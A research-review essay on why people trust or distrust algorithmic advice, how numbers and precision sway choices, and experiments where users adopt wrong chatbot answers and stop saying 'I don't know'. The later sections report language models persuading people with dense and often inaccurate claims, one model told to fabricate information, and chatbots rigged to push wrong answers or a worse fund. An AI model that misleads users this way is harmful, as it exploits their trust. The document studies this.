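In one Facebook field study, researchers ran four advertisements offering either financial or dating advice from either a human or an algorithm. People clicked on the dating advertisement less often when the advice came from an algorithm, but the source made no significant difference for financial advice.

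The other field study is the closest this research comes to testing technical language on people in everyday life. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020) describes two advertisements for dating advice from an algorithm. One simply made the offer. The other added that, according to studies, "using objective, quantifiable data is the best way to choose who to date", and it drew more clicks.

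A click is better evidence than a rating in some ways, because it is an action people take without an experimenter watching. But clicking takes almost no effort, and it shows interest in an offer rather than reliance on advice. Someone may click out of curiosity or to laugh at the idea, and a click doesn't show whether they went on to date the person the algorithm recommended. In the study with four advertisements, click rates ranged from only 0.5 to 2.1 percent, so the results describe a small minority who may not resemble everyone else.

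The successful advertisement presented dating as a matter of measurement, but it also claimed that research had found this approach to be the best, and that claim might have attracted people without any mention of data. Advertising platforms may also show two advertisements to somewhat different audiences if their software predicts different responses. The study is good evidence that the advertisement's wording made an algorithmic dating service more attractive. The stock-index experiment is better evidence that the apparent objectivity of the task was the cause, since it made no such claim about the algorithm's success.

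Algorithms thus had an advantage on dating questions in one set of experiments and a disadvantage in the other. The two findings are compatible because the tasks and the alternatives to the algorithm differed. On Facebook, people were choosing a source of advice for their own lives, and the alternative was a human adviser. The participants who read about Julia and Mike were predicting strangers' feelings, and the alternative was the average guess of people like themselves.

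### Difficult questions and questions about lives

Objective tasks can vary in difficulty. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) asked people to estimate the size of a crowd in a photograph, which anyone with enough patience could confirm. Participants then saw advice described as coming from either an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or the average guess of 5,000 other people.

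In the first of three experiments, the algorithm label raised the weight of advice by 0.11 on easy photographs and by a further 0.04 on difficult ones. In the second, where each participant saw both labels, the algorithm label had a clear advantage only on difficult photographs. People also gave advice under either label more weight when the photograph was difficult. That is reasonable, because people make larger errors on difficult questions and so should give good advice more weight.

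The extra weight participants gave the algorithm is harder to justify. In the first two experiments, the advice was always correct, whichever label it carried, and the average of 5,000 guesses is usually a good estimate. Participants had no evidence that the algorithm was better. They seem to have assumed that machines are good at counting faces, and to have relied on that assumption more as counting by eye became harder.

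In the third experiment, participants received bad advice on half of the questions, at twice the true number. They gave bad advice less weight than good advice, by about 0.11 if it came from the crowd and 0.14 if it came from the algorithm. This fits the finding of Dietvorst and colleagues that people punish algorithms more harshly for errors, although participants here saw no track record and had to spot implausible figures themselves. Bogert and colleagues also found no sign that more accurate participants favoured the algorithm more than others did.

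Prahl (2018), in *Mortal Versus Machine*, tested whether people treat machine advice differently when a question has no demonstrable answer. The analysis covered 675 participants, who each made 20 forecasts from graphs of past data. One group made forecasts about hospital supplies, such as the share of surgical gloves to order in each size. The other group saw the same graphs but made decisions about humanitarian relief, such as how to divide a food shipment between two refugee camps where people were starving. The advice came from either a computer program or an experienced doctor. After each round, participants saw the size of their error and its consequences. In these scenarios, an error of one percent cost the hospital 1,000 dollars or led to the deaths of 100 refugees.

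Prahl predicted that people would use automated advice less than human advice in the relief task, where lives were at stake. In the first ten rounds they used the two about equally. The average weight on automated advice was slightly higher for relief (0.56) than for hospital supplies (0.52), and the type of task did not significantly change the difference between the weight people gave the program's advice and the weight they gave the doctor's.

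The experiment is a weaker test of value judgments than its scenario suggests. On a seven-point scale, agreement that the task had no right answers averaged 2.6 in the relief group and 2.3 in the hospital group, so both groups mostly thought it had right answers. This was reasonable, because the screen showed them after every round how wrong they had been. A real decision about how to share food between camps might involve choosing between saving the most lives and giving each camp an equal chance, and no error percentage could settle that choice. The relief and hospital groups did differ strongly in how much they felt the task was about human life, averaging 5.6 and 2.9 respectively.

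In both of Prahl's tasks, participants rated the doctor as more expert than the program, and the doctor's advice as more appropriate and more useful. The differences were between 0.36 and 0.62 in Cohen's *d*, which is considerable given that the advice was equally accurate. These ratings alone would suggest that people ignore the program, but their forecasts showed no apparent aversion to it. The 26-task study also relied on ratings, so part of the apparent distrust of algorithms in subjective tasks may not affect people's decisions.

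### Perceived capability and personal treatment

Marketing researchers have also distinguished practical purchases from purchases for pleasure. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search* (2026) cites a 2022 comparison of the two by Longoni and Cian as evidence that people's uptake of advice depends on the domain. Objectivity could explain such a difference, since a vacuum cleaner's suction is easier to measure than the pleasure of a novel. But shoppers might instead think that a computer is good at comparing specifications and can't judge what a novel is like to read. In that case, their trust would depend on what they think the machine can do, and objectivity would matter only as a clue to that.

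Qin and colleagues tested a version of this idea in *AI Aversion or Appreciation*, a 2025 meta-analysis (a statistical combination of earlier studies). They proposed that people prefer AI to humans only if they think both that AI is more capable than humans at the task and that the task does not need personal treatment. According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, the team combined more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. Independent coders rated each decision context for AI's perceived capability and for the need for personalization.

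The team also had 13 coders rate 93 decision contexts on how much logical reasoning they involve. This rating resembles the objectivity that Castelo and colleagues studied, so the two accounts can be compared. The table shows average preferences in units of Cohen's *d*. Positive numbers mean people preferred AI, and negative numbers mean they preferred humans.

| Decision context | Little need for personal treatment | Much need for personal treatment |
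|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | 0.20 | −0.36 |
| AI seems less capable | −0.70 | −0.40 |
| Much logical reasoning | −0.20 | −0.39 |
| Little logical reasoning | 0.08 | −0.49 |

The upper half of the table, which divides contexts at the median ratings, supports the capability account. People preferred AI only where it seemed capable and personal treatment seemed unnecessary. Where personal treatment mattered little, the difference between high and low capability was 0.90, which is large for psychology.

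The lower half gives the objectivity account little support. People did not prefer AI in contexts that called for logical reasoning. The only positive average was for contexts that called for little reasoning and little personal treatment, but it came from just 12 samples, so the true average could easily be zero or negative. Emotional contexts also differed little from others after accounting for capability. For capable AI, the averages were 0.18 in emotional contexts and 0.07 in others. For less capable AI, they were −0.50 and −0.53. People seem to reject AI in emotional matters mainly when they doubt that it can handle them well.

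MIT Sloan reports that people tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales or estimating the period of a painting. Patients are more reluctant to have AI diagnose skin cancer, even though it performs well, because they want someone to consider their particular case. Objectivity alone would not predict this reluctance, since the diagnosis is a factual question. The need for personal treatment can also depend on who is asked. A recruiter may regard screening CVs as an impersonal job for a machine, while applicants think of their careers as highly personal, even though the task is equally objective for both.

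It's not surprising that ratings of how capable AI seems at a task, compared with humans, predict whether people want AI to do it, because the two judgments are so similar. Contexts that differ in how capable AI seems may also differ in ways that nobody rated. Results varied widely even among similar contexts. In the group that favoured AI on average, about 80 percent of comparable new results should fall between −0.26 and 0.66, according to the meta-analysis, and this range includes a moderate preference for humans.

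The meta-analysis also combined experiments on advice with surveys of whether job applicants find automated interviews fair and whether readers believe computer-written news. People who feel unfairly treated by an algorithm may still take its advice. The newest articles in the meta-analysis date from 2022, so the averages mostly describe attitudes to robots, recommendation systems and statistical tools. Chatbots have since become far more capable, and they tailor their replies to what each user tells them. If the account is right, both changes should make people more willing to consult AI on personal matters, including those that used to seem too subjective for a machine.

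The objectivity and capability accounts are sometimes compatible. Castelo and colleagues found that making a task seem more objective also made algorithms seem more effective at it, so technical framing may raise trust by changing what people believe the machine can do. They also found that evidence of an algorithm's superior performance persuaded people less when the task seemed subjective. People's beliefs about what machines can do are thus partly stereotypes, which evidence corrects slowly. Someone who follows an AI because the task sounds mathematical may be relying on a marketer's description of the task.

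*Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) distinguishes people who avoid algorithms because they think them less able from people who would avoid even an equally able one. In the experiment, participants judged answers to objective and subjective economic questions, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had produced each answer. They did not systematically favour the human answers.

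Antoniou's participants did not prefer human answers even on the subjective half of the questions, as they should have if subjective questions made people distrust machines as such. This was perhaps partly because they could read and judge the answers themselves. A person who sees only a number, or the name of a service in an advertisement, has to rely mostly on beliefs about what humans and machines are good at. Most people who consult a chatbot are more like Antoniou's participants, since they can read a complete answer before deciding whether to accept it.

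## What numbers and precision add to persuasion

A chatbot's answer usually mixes words with numbers, and readers may be swayed both by what the numbers mean and by which points are given as numbers. Most research on this has used hotel listings, price tags and charity ratings rather than AI, so it shows how numbers affect choices in general. Only a few studies have tested whether a machine's numbers have the same effect.

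### Numbers on one side of a choice

*Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 preregistered experiments with more than 23,000 participants. Participants typically chose between two options, each better on one attribute. Some saw the first attribute as a number and the second in words or pictures, and others saw the reverse. People tended to favour the option that was better on the attribute given as a number, a pattern the researchers call quantification fixation. By their count, 20 of the experiments showed it, and the other tested a possible explanation.

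In one experiment, 1,000 people imagined booking a holiday. Hotel Milton cost 100 dollars a night and had three stars, while Hotel Luxe cost 400 dollars and had five. Half the participants saw the prices in digits and the ratings as rows of star icons. The other half saw the ratings in digits (3.0 and 5.0) and the prices as rows of cash symbols. Everyone knew that prices ran from 100 to 500 dollars and ratings from one to five stars, so they could work out that each cash symbol stood for about 100 dollars. Of those who saw the prices in digits, 33.0 percent chose Luxe, compared with 51.6 percent of those who saw the ratings in digits.

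Everyone faced the same trade-off, two extra stars for 300 dollars. A traveller who values a star at 150 dollars a night would be indifferent between the hotels. If digits add a tenth to the weight this traveller gives to ratings, the extra stars are worth 330 dollars and the traveller would choose Luxe, but the same increase in the weight of price would lead to Milton. Someone who values a star at 300 dollars would choose Luxe in both cases. A small change in weights can therefore reverse many choices if many people are nearly indifferent, so the difference of 18.6 percentage points doesn't mean that numbers overwhelm strong preferences.

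Another experiment shows that the mixture of formats matters more than the presence of numbers. Its 2,000 participants decided which of two software engineers to promote. The first had a 95 percent chance of advancing through the ranks and a 70 percent chance of staying with the company, and the second had chances of 80 and 90 percent. Where words replaced the numbers, participants saw a key explaining, for example, that "almost certain" meant 95 percent.

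| What appeared as a number | Share who promoted the first engineer |
|---|---|
| Both chances | 27.9% |
| Neither chance | 32.7% |
| Only the chance of advancing | 44.2% |
| Only the chance of staying | 21.8% |

Choices did not differ significantly between the all-number and all-word versions, but they shifted when only one chance was given as a number, even though participants could use the key to translate the other. Chang and colleagues point out that some attributes are easier to quantify than others. Salary and paid leave, for example, are easier to express as numbers than a company's culture. A chatbot that compares two job offers could therefore lead people towards the better-paid one without recommending either.

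The researchers think people give more weight to numbers because numbers are easy to compare. To test this, they asked 2,000 people to choose between two park proposals, one with a higher score for benefit to the community and the other for efficiency. Each participant saw one attribute in digits and the other in a bar graph. Some saw easy numbers, 75/100 and 25/100, while others saw the same proportions in a form that is harder to compare, 51/68 and 23/92. With the easy numbers, 84.1 percent chose the more beneficial park when benefit was in digits, and 75.0 percent did when efficiency was. With the harder numbers, the shares were 72.7 and 78.4 percent, so the advantage of digits reversed slightly. The bar graph was probably easier to read than 51/68.

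Several other explanations fit the results less well. *Supplementary Materials for "Does counting change what counts?"* reports that, in one experiment, people judged a restaurant's cost to be more important than travel time about equally often, whichever of the two they saw as a number. The effect persisted when the researchers replaced exact figures with ranges or made people wait ten seconds. In a further experiment, 77.6 percent of participants correctly saw that the options differed by the same amount on both attributes. Most people apparently understood the information in both formats but found numbers easier to use.

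Skill with numbers did not measurably reduce their influence either. A nationally representative sample of 602 Americans chose which of two environmental charities would receive a real one-dollar donation. One charity scored higher for accountability and finance, and the other for culture and community. People chose the first charity 56.0 percent of the time when its strong point was shown as a number, and 25.9 percent of the time when the other charity's strong point was. Scores on a short numeracy test did not significantly change the size of the effect. People who said they were comfortable with numbers showed a larger effect than those who were not.

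The harm from this tendency is easiest to measure when a choice has a right answer. In a hiring task, participants chose a candidate and earned five cents for each trivia question that candidate had answered correctly. Candidates' scores on a maths game predicted their trivia results better than their scores on a game about angles did. Participants earned about 6 percent less when the angles scores were shown in digits than when the maths scores were.

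The charity and park choices have no correct answer, so quantification fixation affects some value judgments too. Chang and colleagues suspect that it could vanish or reverse where numbers seem distasteful, as in ethical trade-offs or the choice of a romantic partner, but they did not test this. Their experiments concern the attributes of options rather than advice from an AI, so they show that numbers can influence a choice, but not that numbers increase deference to AI.

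### Why $29.75 can have more influence than $30

People's estimates tend to stay close to a figure they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring, and they often stay closer to a precise figure than to a round one. One explanation is that precise figures make people think in smaller steps, so they adjust by cents rather than dollars. Another is that people assume the precision was included for a reason. For example, if a friend reports a marathon winner's time to the hundredth of a second, listeners may infer that the race was close.

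Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, separated these explanations by changing the source of a price. They asked 112 Americans to estimate what a retailer pays for a DVD drive that sells for either $30 or $29.75. Half read that this was the price at a major retailer. The other half picked three retailers from a list and watched a computer program appear to calculate the average price. The table shows how far below the selling price participants estimated the retailer's cost to be.

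| Source of the price | Price of $30 | Price of $29.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | $8.20 below | $4.70 below |
| Computer program | $7.60 below | $8.10 below |

Estimates stayed closer to the precise price only when it came from the retailer. If precise figures just made people think in smaller steps, the program's figure should have had the same effect. Zhang and Schwarz argue that people expect a human speaker to be no more exact than the purpose requires, so they treat unusual precision as informative. People don't expect this of a program, which prints whatever the calculation produces.

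The experiment was small, with about 28 people in each group, and the two sources differed in other ways. The program's figure was an average of three prices, which would rarely be round, while the retailer's was a single price that someone had set. In a second experiment with a human source, precision also stopped mattering when it was irrelevant to the question. Giving the shooting percentage of the fifth-ranked basketball player as 50.2 rather than 50 raised estimates for the player ranked eighth but not for the one ranked 108th.

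By contrast, Kim, Giroux and Lee (2021) found in five studies that consumers evaluated an AI's information more favourably, and were more willing to act on it, when it came in a precise format. Trust in the AI statistically accounted for the effect in three of the studies. The effect depended on the accuracy of the AI's information and the quality of the recommended products.

Both findings may be right. Zhang and Schwarz measured how far people's estimates moved from a price, while Kim and colleagues measured evaluations and intentions. The price program also only averaged figures from shops that the participants had chosen, whereas an AI that recommends products appears to make its own judgment, so people may take a precise figure from it as evidence of careful analysis.

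Chatbots resemble both a speaker and a procedure. They answer in conversation and adjust their wording to the user, but most people know that software produces the answer. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how language models express doubt, reviews how people use numbers in conversation. Listeners usually take round numbers as approximate and others as exact. Calling 52 "about 50" is normally acceptable, but calling 50 "52" can seem misleading. Speakers also round to commit themselves less when they don't know the exact value.

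Precision is good evidence of knowledge if a source tends to be precise only when it knows the figure. Suppose that advisers who know a figure state it precisely 80 percent of the time, and those who are guessing do so 20 percent of the time. A precise figure then multiplies the odds that the adviser knows by four. If a program prints two decimals whether or not it has good data, its precision should not change the odds at all. A language model can write "73.4" as easily as "about 70", so users who treat it like a careful speaker may trust its figures more than they should.

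Written conversation may encourage this mistake. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*, the psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer and colleagues propose that precise numbers signal confidence when people can't see each other's faces. They asked volunteers to judge other people's answers to geography questions about distances, which, unlike an employee's integrity, can be known to two decimals. Some answers were given as "21 miles" and others as "20.85 miles".

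### Experts and very precise figures

Precision can also arouse suspicion. *The too-much precision effect* (Loschelder, Friese and colleagues, 2016) reports five negotiation experiments with 1,320 experts and amateurs. In the first, 223 German estate agents and 230 people without professional negotiating experience read the same detailed house listing, with asking prices that ranged from a round 980,000 euros to figures such as 978,781.63. Participants then made a counteroffer and stated the most they would pay.

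Among amateurs, each additional digit of precision raised this maximum by about 30,000 euros on average. The agents' maximum also rose at first, but on the fitted curve it peaked between four and five digits, with prices such as 978,800 or 978,790 euros, and then fell. The agents, who averaged 17 years in the business, thought a seller who quoted cents on a house was less competent. Amateurs tended to see greater precision as a sign of competence across the whole range. In the later experiments, experts stopped penalising very precise prices when the seller gave a convincing reason for them. This may matter for chatbots, which can supply a plausible reason for almost any figure.

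Advice is supposed to help, unlike an asking price, which comes from an opponent who wants more money. In *How numeric advice precision affects advice taking*, Schultze and Loschelder (2020) tested whether too much precision also backfires in advice. In their preregistered experiment with 195 participants, people took more advice as it became more precise, though the relationship was not strong. They found no point at which extra precision backfired. Participants who thought the advice was better also followed it more, which fits the idea that people use precision to judge quality. But the experiment did not manipulate perceived quality, so it can't establish that perceived quality caused the effect.

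Giving precise advisers some additional weight is reasonable if they are more accurate. But an AI does not become more accurate when its developer displays another decimal place. If an AI's estimates usually miss by 10 points, 73.4 and 73 deserve the same weight.

### Mathematics as decoration

*The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) tested meaningless mathematics, whereas the numbers in the examples so far mean something, even if they look too exact. Eriksson recruited 200 American adults online who reported having a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research. Each participant read the abstracts of two published papers, one about food sharing among the Meriam people of the Torres Strait and one about how a criminal record affects job applications, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100.

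Eriksson added a sentence to the end of one of the two abstracts, chosen at random, announcing "a mathematical model" of "sequential effects", followed by an equation. The addition was adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract otherwise mentioned sequential effects or explained the symbols. The table shows how much higher participants rated the abstract with the equation than the one without it.

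| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage of the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The overall advantage was modest, less than a quarter of the 21-point standard deviation. It was significant in the humanities and social sciences and in the "other" group. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100. Only 16 participants had medical degrees, so the average for medicine is compatible with either no effect or a substantial one.

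Mathematical training may explain the difference between fields, but people with science degrees differ from others in many ways, and Eriksson did not test this explanation. Participants reported their own qualifications. They earned 50 cents for about five minutes' work, so they had little reason to puzzle over an odd equation. All of them saw the same equation. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication. Eriksson cites similar work by Weisberg and colleagues, who found that irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of psychological phenomena more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists.

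Expertise seems to help people notice numbers or symbols that don't belong, as with the estate agents and the scientists. It may help less with quantification fixation, where every number is correct and relevant but people give too little weight to whatever isn't expressed as a number. Someone who could spot a meaningless "ethics equation" in a chatbot's answer might still give too much weight to the one consideration it expressed in euros.

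Eriksson measured how much readers admired a paper, not whether they relied on it. A reader who rates a paper five points higher because it contains an equation may not accept its conclusion. Similarly, clicks on the dating advertisement do not necessarily show that people accepted what it said.

### Dense factual claims

Larger experiments measure whether chatbots change people's opinions, but they count factual claims rather than numbers. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

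The researchers gave the models one of eight strategies at random. Models told to focus on facts and evidence raised agreement by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than this basic instruction, even though political opinions usually rest partly on values. Strategies that produced more checkable claims also tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points for each additional claim.

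These claims were often wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI with web search to check more than 466,000 of them, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The AI rated 81 percent of all claims as accurate. For claims by the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the figure was 62 percent when researchers told the model to use information and 78 percent with the other strategies. GPT-4o also made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information strategy, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise. At these rates, a typical conversation using the information strategy contained at least nine inaccurate claims and roughly 16 accurate ones, compared with about two inaccurate and eight accurate claims otherwise.

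The models' persuasiveness did not come from false claims. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not persuade people significantly more. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. They are still a concern, because later evidence suggests that listeners mostly can't recognise them.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters who could prepare in advance and earn bonuses for success. The AI shifted opinions on British policy by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per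 conversation, and it was no more persuasive than debaters who had been coached.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with 75 percent for the number of accurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot.

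The comparison between groups can't isolate the effect of claims, because groups that made more claims also differed in other ways. The limit on the AI changed the length and speed of its replies as well as the number of claims. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than word count when the researchers analysed both together, which suggests that length alone doesn't explain the persuasion. Listeners may find each claim convincing, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that persuades them. They may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

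The AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again five to ten months later. In a separate experiment, an AI that gave concrete facts about what donations achieve persuaded people to give an additional 21 pence from a one-pound bonus to Save the Children, and professional fundraisers persuaded them to give about 7 pence more. The facts may have helped, but no group spoke to the same AI without them, so their effect is unknown.

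If a voter opposes a rent cap because an AI reports that a similar cap reduced the number of homes for rent, the voter is deferring only on a fact, which is the kind of deference Howell finds least troubling. But a person who hears 37 claims in 15 minutes can check few of them.

A chatbot can also steer people when the right answer requires no value judgment. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, offered participants two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced the share of people who chose correctly by almost 30 percentage points, and one that promoted the better fund raised it by more than 20. Paid human advisers also influenced the choice, but less. The results do not show how much of the chatbots' influence came from figures.

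The political experiments show that dense information persuades people on questions that involve values. But checkable claims don't have to contain numbers, so the experiments don't show whether numbers are more persuasive than the same information in words.

### No direct test on value questions

The most direct test of whether numbers increase deference to AI on value questions would give people the same AI recommendation on a moral or policy question, with numbers for some and without them for others. No published experiment appears to have done this. The claim that numbers increase this deference is therefore an inference from studies of other choices and other sources.

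The closest experiments vary whether a recommendation comes with reasons. In *Justification optional*, the published version of the bridge experiment by Krügel and colleagues, 1,269 participants accepted advice without an argument as readily as advice with one. The researchers suggest that advice mainly offers people an easy way out of a dilemma. If so, a number might add as little as an argument did. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) also compared AI moral answers with and without reasoning. It warns that reasoned justifications can make an AI seem unbiased and give its influence "a deceptive sense of objectivity". Numbers might well add to this impression, but the experiment did not vary them.

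Park and colleagues used language models to rewrite moral dilemmas as first-person scenarios and to generate advice with different recommendations and different value-based justifications. The same method could easily produce versions with and without numbers, but it would be hard to keep the information constant. Suppose some readers are told that a friend reported for cheating would "probably" lose their licence, and others are told that the chance is 70 percent. The second version is more informative unless readers know that "probably" means 70 percent. A key like the one in the promotion experiment would solve this.

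A good test would also separate numbers that give people relevant information from numbers that only restate a verdict. The chance of losing a licence may properly affect the decision, but an "ethical score" of 8.7 out of 10 for reporting the friend adds no reason to report them unless the AI explains how it weighed loyalty against fairness. If the score swayed people more than the same verdict in words, and this difference was larger when the verdict came from an AI than from a person, that would be strong evidence of unwarranted deference to a machine's numbers.

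Existing studies point to different outcomes. Quantification fixation suggests that people would be less willing to report if only the friend's losses had a figure attached, and more willing if only the harm to other candidates did. It gives no reason to expect a larger effect from an AI than from a human adviser. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that precise figures might raise trust in the AI itself. But people may also be offended to see a friendship scored to one decimal place, which could make them less likely to follow the advice.

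## Following wrong AI answers to questions that can be checked

Users can check many of a chatbot's answers, such as the total cost of a loan, but recent experiments suggest that this only weakly protects them from its mistakes. Researchers gave people questions with definite answers, let them consult a chatbot that was sometimes or always wrong, and counted how often they adopted its wrong answers.

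### Why people leave answers unchecked

Many of these experiments use puzzles like those in the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of questions with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people first think of 10 cents. The psychologists Kahneman and Frederick, quoted in the blog post *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, explain that $1.10 splits naturally into $1 and 10 cents, and that 10 cents seems about the right price for a ball. But then the bat would cost $1.10, and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05 and the total $1.10.

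Checking the tempting answer takes only two short sums, but people must think the check is worth doing. Suppose a right answer is worth 20 cents to a user who believes the chatbot is wrong one time in ten. To that user, a check that catches and corrects every error is worth 2 cents on average, which may not seem enough for half a minute's thought. If the chatbot is actually wrong half the time, the check is worth 10 cents, but the user won't know this until something reveals the errors.

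Being able to check an answer in principle helps even less if the person can't do the check. In *Slower is not always better*, Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues (2017) studied how long people spent on the original three questions of the Cognitive Reflection Test, and concluded that unwillingness to think hard plays only a limited role in wrong answers. Some people evidently make an effort and still fail. They would also struggle to notice a chatbot's error, because they would have to understand "costs $1 more" to see that 10 cents is wrong, just as they would to solve the bat-and-ball puzzle themselves.

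A chatbot can also state a wrong answer as smoothly as a correct one and add an explanation. The user then gets no hint that the answer needs checking, whereas an unsure classmate might say "ten cents, I think".

### A chatbot that is right or wrong at random

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how people respond to wrong AI answers in three experiments with 1,372 participants, who answered 9,593 questions in total. Each participant saw seven puzzles with numerical answers, adapted from the test.

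The first experiment took place in a university laboratory with 359 people. Of these, 121 worked alone and 238 could open a chatbot based on GPT-4o next to each question. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation in both cases. Participants did not have to consult it or accept its answer.

| First experiment | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
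|---|---|---|
| Opened the chatbot (share of all questions) | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Followed its answer (share of questions where they opened it) | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Opened it and followed its answer (share of all questions) | about 50% | about 42% |
| Answered correctly (share of all questions) | 71.0% | 31.5% |

People who worked alone answered 45.8 percent of questions correctly. A correct chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points from that level, and a wrong one lowered it by 14. People followed four in five wrong answers when they had opened the chatbot, but only about 42 percent when counting every question on which it was wrong, whether or not they had opened it.

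Even that share overstates the damage, because many people would have given the chatbot's wrong answer anyway. If a chatbot has no effect when nobody opens it, the 14-point loss comes entirely from the 52.8 percent of questions on which people opened it. That amounts to about 27 extra errors for every 100 times people opened a wrong chatbot, although they followed its answer about 80 of those times. In roughly two-thirds of the cases where people followed a wrong answer, they would probably have been wrong without help. The experiment did not record what people thought before they saw the advice, so its agreement fraction has the problem that Raees and Papangelis describe.

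Shaw and Nave define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, and contrast it with handing a specific task to a tool such as a calculator. But in their analysis they count following a wrong answer as surrender no matter how much thought the participant gave it. A participant who read the explanation, worked through it and found it convincing was mistaken but did not defer in the strict sense, so the experiments measure reliance on errors well but deference less directly.

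They also propose that AI has become a third system of thought, alongside intuition and deliberation. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), they think it now influences decisions as much as the other two. The experiments can't establish claims this broad, because they used only one kind of puzzle and put the chatbot on the same page as the puzzle.

The chatbot also made people more confident in their answers overall. Those with access to it reported average confidence of 77.0 percent, compared with 65.3 percent for those without it. Some increase was reasonable, because the chatbot's good answers helped more than its bad ones hurt. But average accuracy rose only from about 46 to 51 percent, so the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from roughly 20 points to 26. People who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

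In the second experiment, 485 people answered similar questions, and about half of them had only 30 seconds for each. On the one question each person answered without the chatbot, the time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 percent. Among people with the time limit who opened the chatbot at least twice, accuracy was 71.3 percent when the chatbot was right and 12.1 percent when it was wrong. The limit did not make people noticeably more or less selective about which of the chatbot's answers they followed.

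The third experiment gave some of its 450 participants a reason to check. They earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned straight away whether each answer was right.

| Third experiment | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
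| Wrong answers rejected (share of those seen) | 20.0% | 42.3% |

Payment and feedback together doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong answers, without making them reject more of the right ones. Yet compared with having no chatbot, having a wrong one lowered accuracy by about 19 points with payment and feedback, and by about 12 points without them. People given payment and feedback solved more puzzles alone, so they had more correct answers to lose. Because the experiment always combined payment with feedback, it can't show which of them made people more careful. Feedback may have mattered a good deal, since it revealed that the chatbot was often wrong and so made checking more worthwhile.

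Across all three experiments, when people opened a chatbot that gave a wrong answer, they adopted that answer 73.2 percent of the time. People who trusted AI more did so more often. Those who did well on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed hard thinking, were more likely to reject the error and find the right answer.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Participants in these experiments had to give an answer, but people outside the laboratory can often say they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants had that option. Everyone answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Some could also get advice from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, which was nearly always wrong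 because the researchers had chosen questions it would get wrong.

The questions do not have numerical answers, but anyone with the film can check the answers. The AI's answer does not help with checking because a colour, unlike the highlighted route through a maze in Fok and Weld's example, does not show how the AI arrived at it.

The table shows the share of questions that people did not answer. Blank responses, random typing and statements such as "I don't know" all counted as not answering. In the versions with money, people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

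| Version of the experiment | No AI | AI available |
|---|---|---|
| AI consulted live, no money | 36% | 6% |
| Recorded AI answers, no money | 44% | 3% |
| Confidence ratings added, no money | 17% | 1% |
| Confidence ratings added, money | 21% | 2% |
| No confidence ratings, no money | 32% | 2% |
| No confidence ratings, frequent reminders about money | 41% | 8% |
| AI answers shown automatically, no money | 35% | 1% |
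| AI answers shown automatically, money | 39% | 7% |

People had less reason to say "I don't know" once they had seen an answer. That would be welcome with a reliable AI, but here the answers got worse. In the versions without money, people who had no AI answered 27.5 percent of questions correctly on average, while those who could use it answered 9.2 percent correctly. The AI must have led some people to abandon answers they knew or would have guessed correctly. Average confidence in the version without money rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a scale from 0 to 100.

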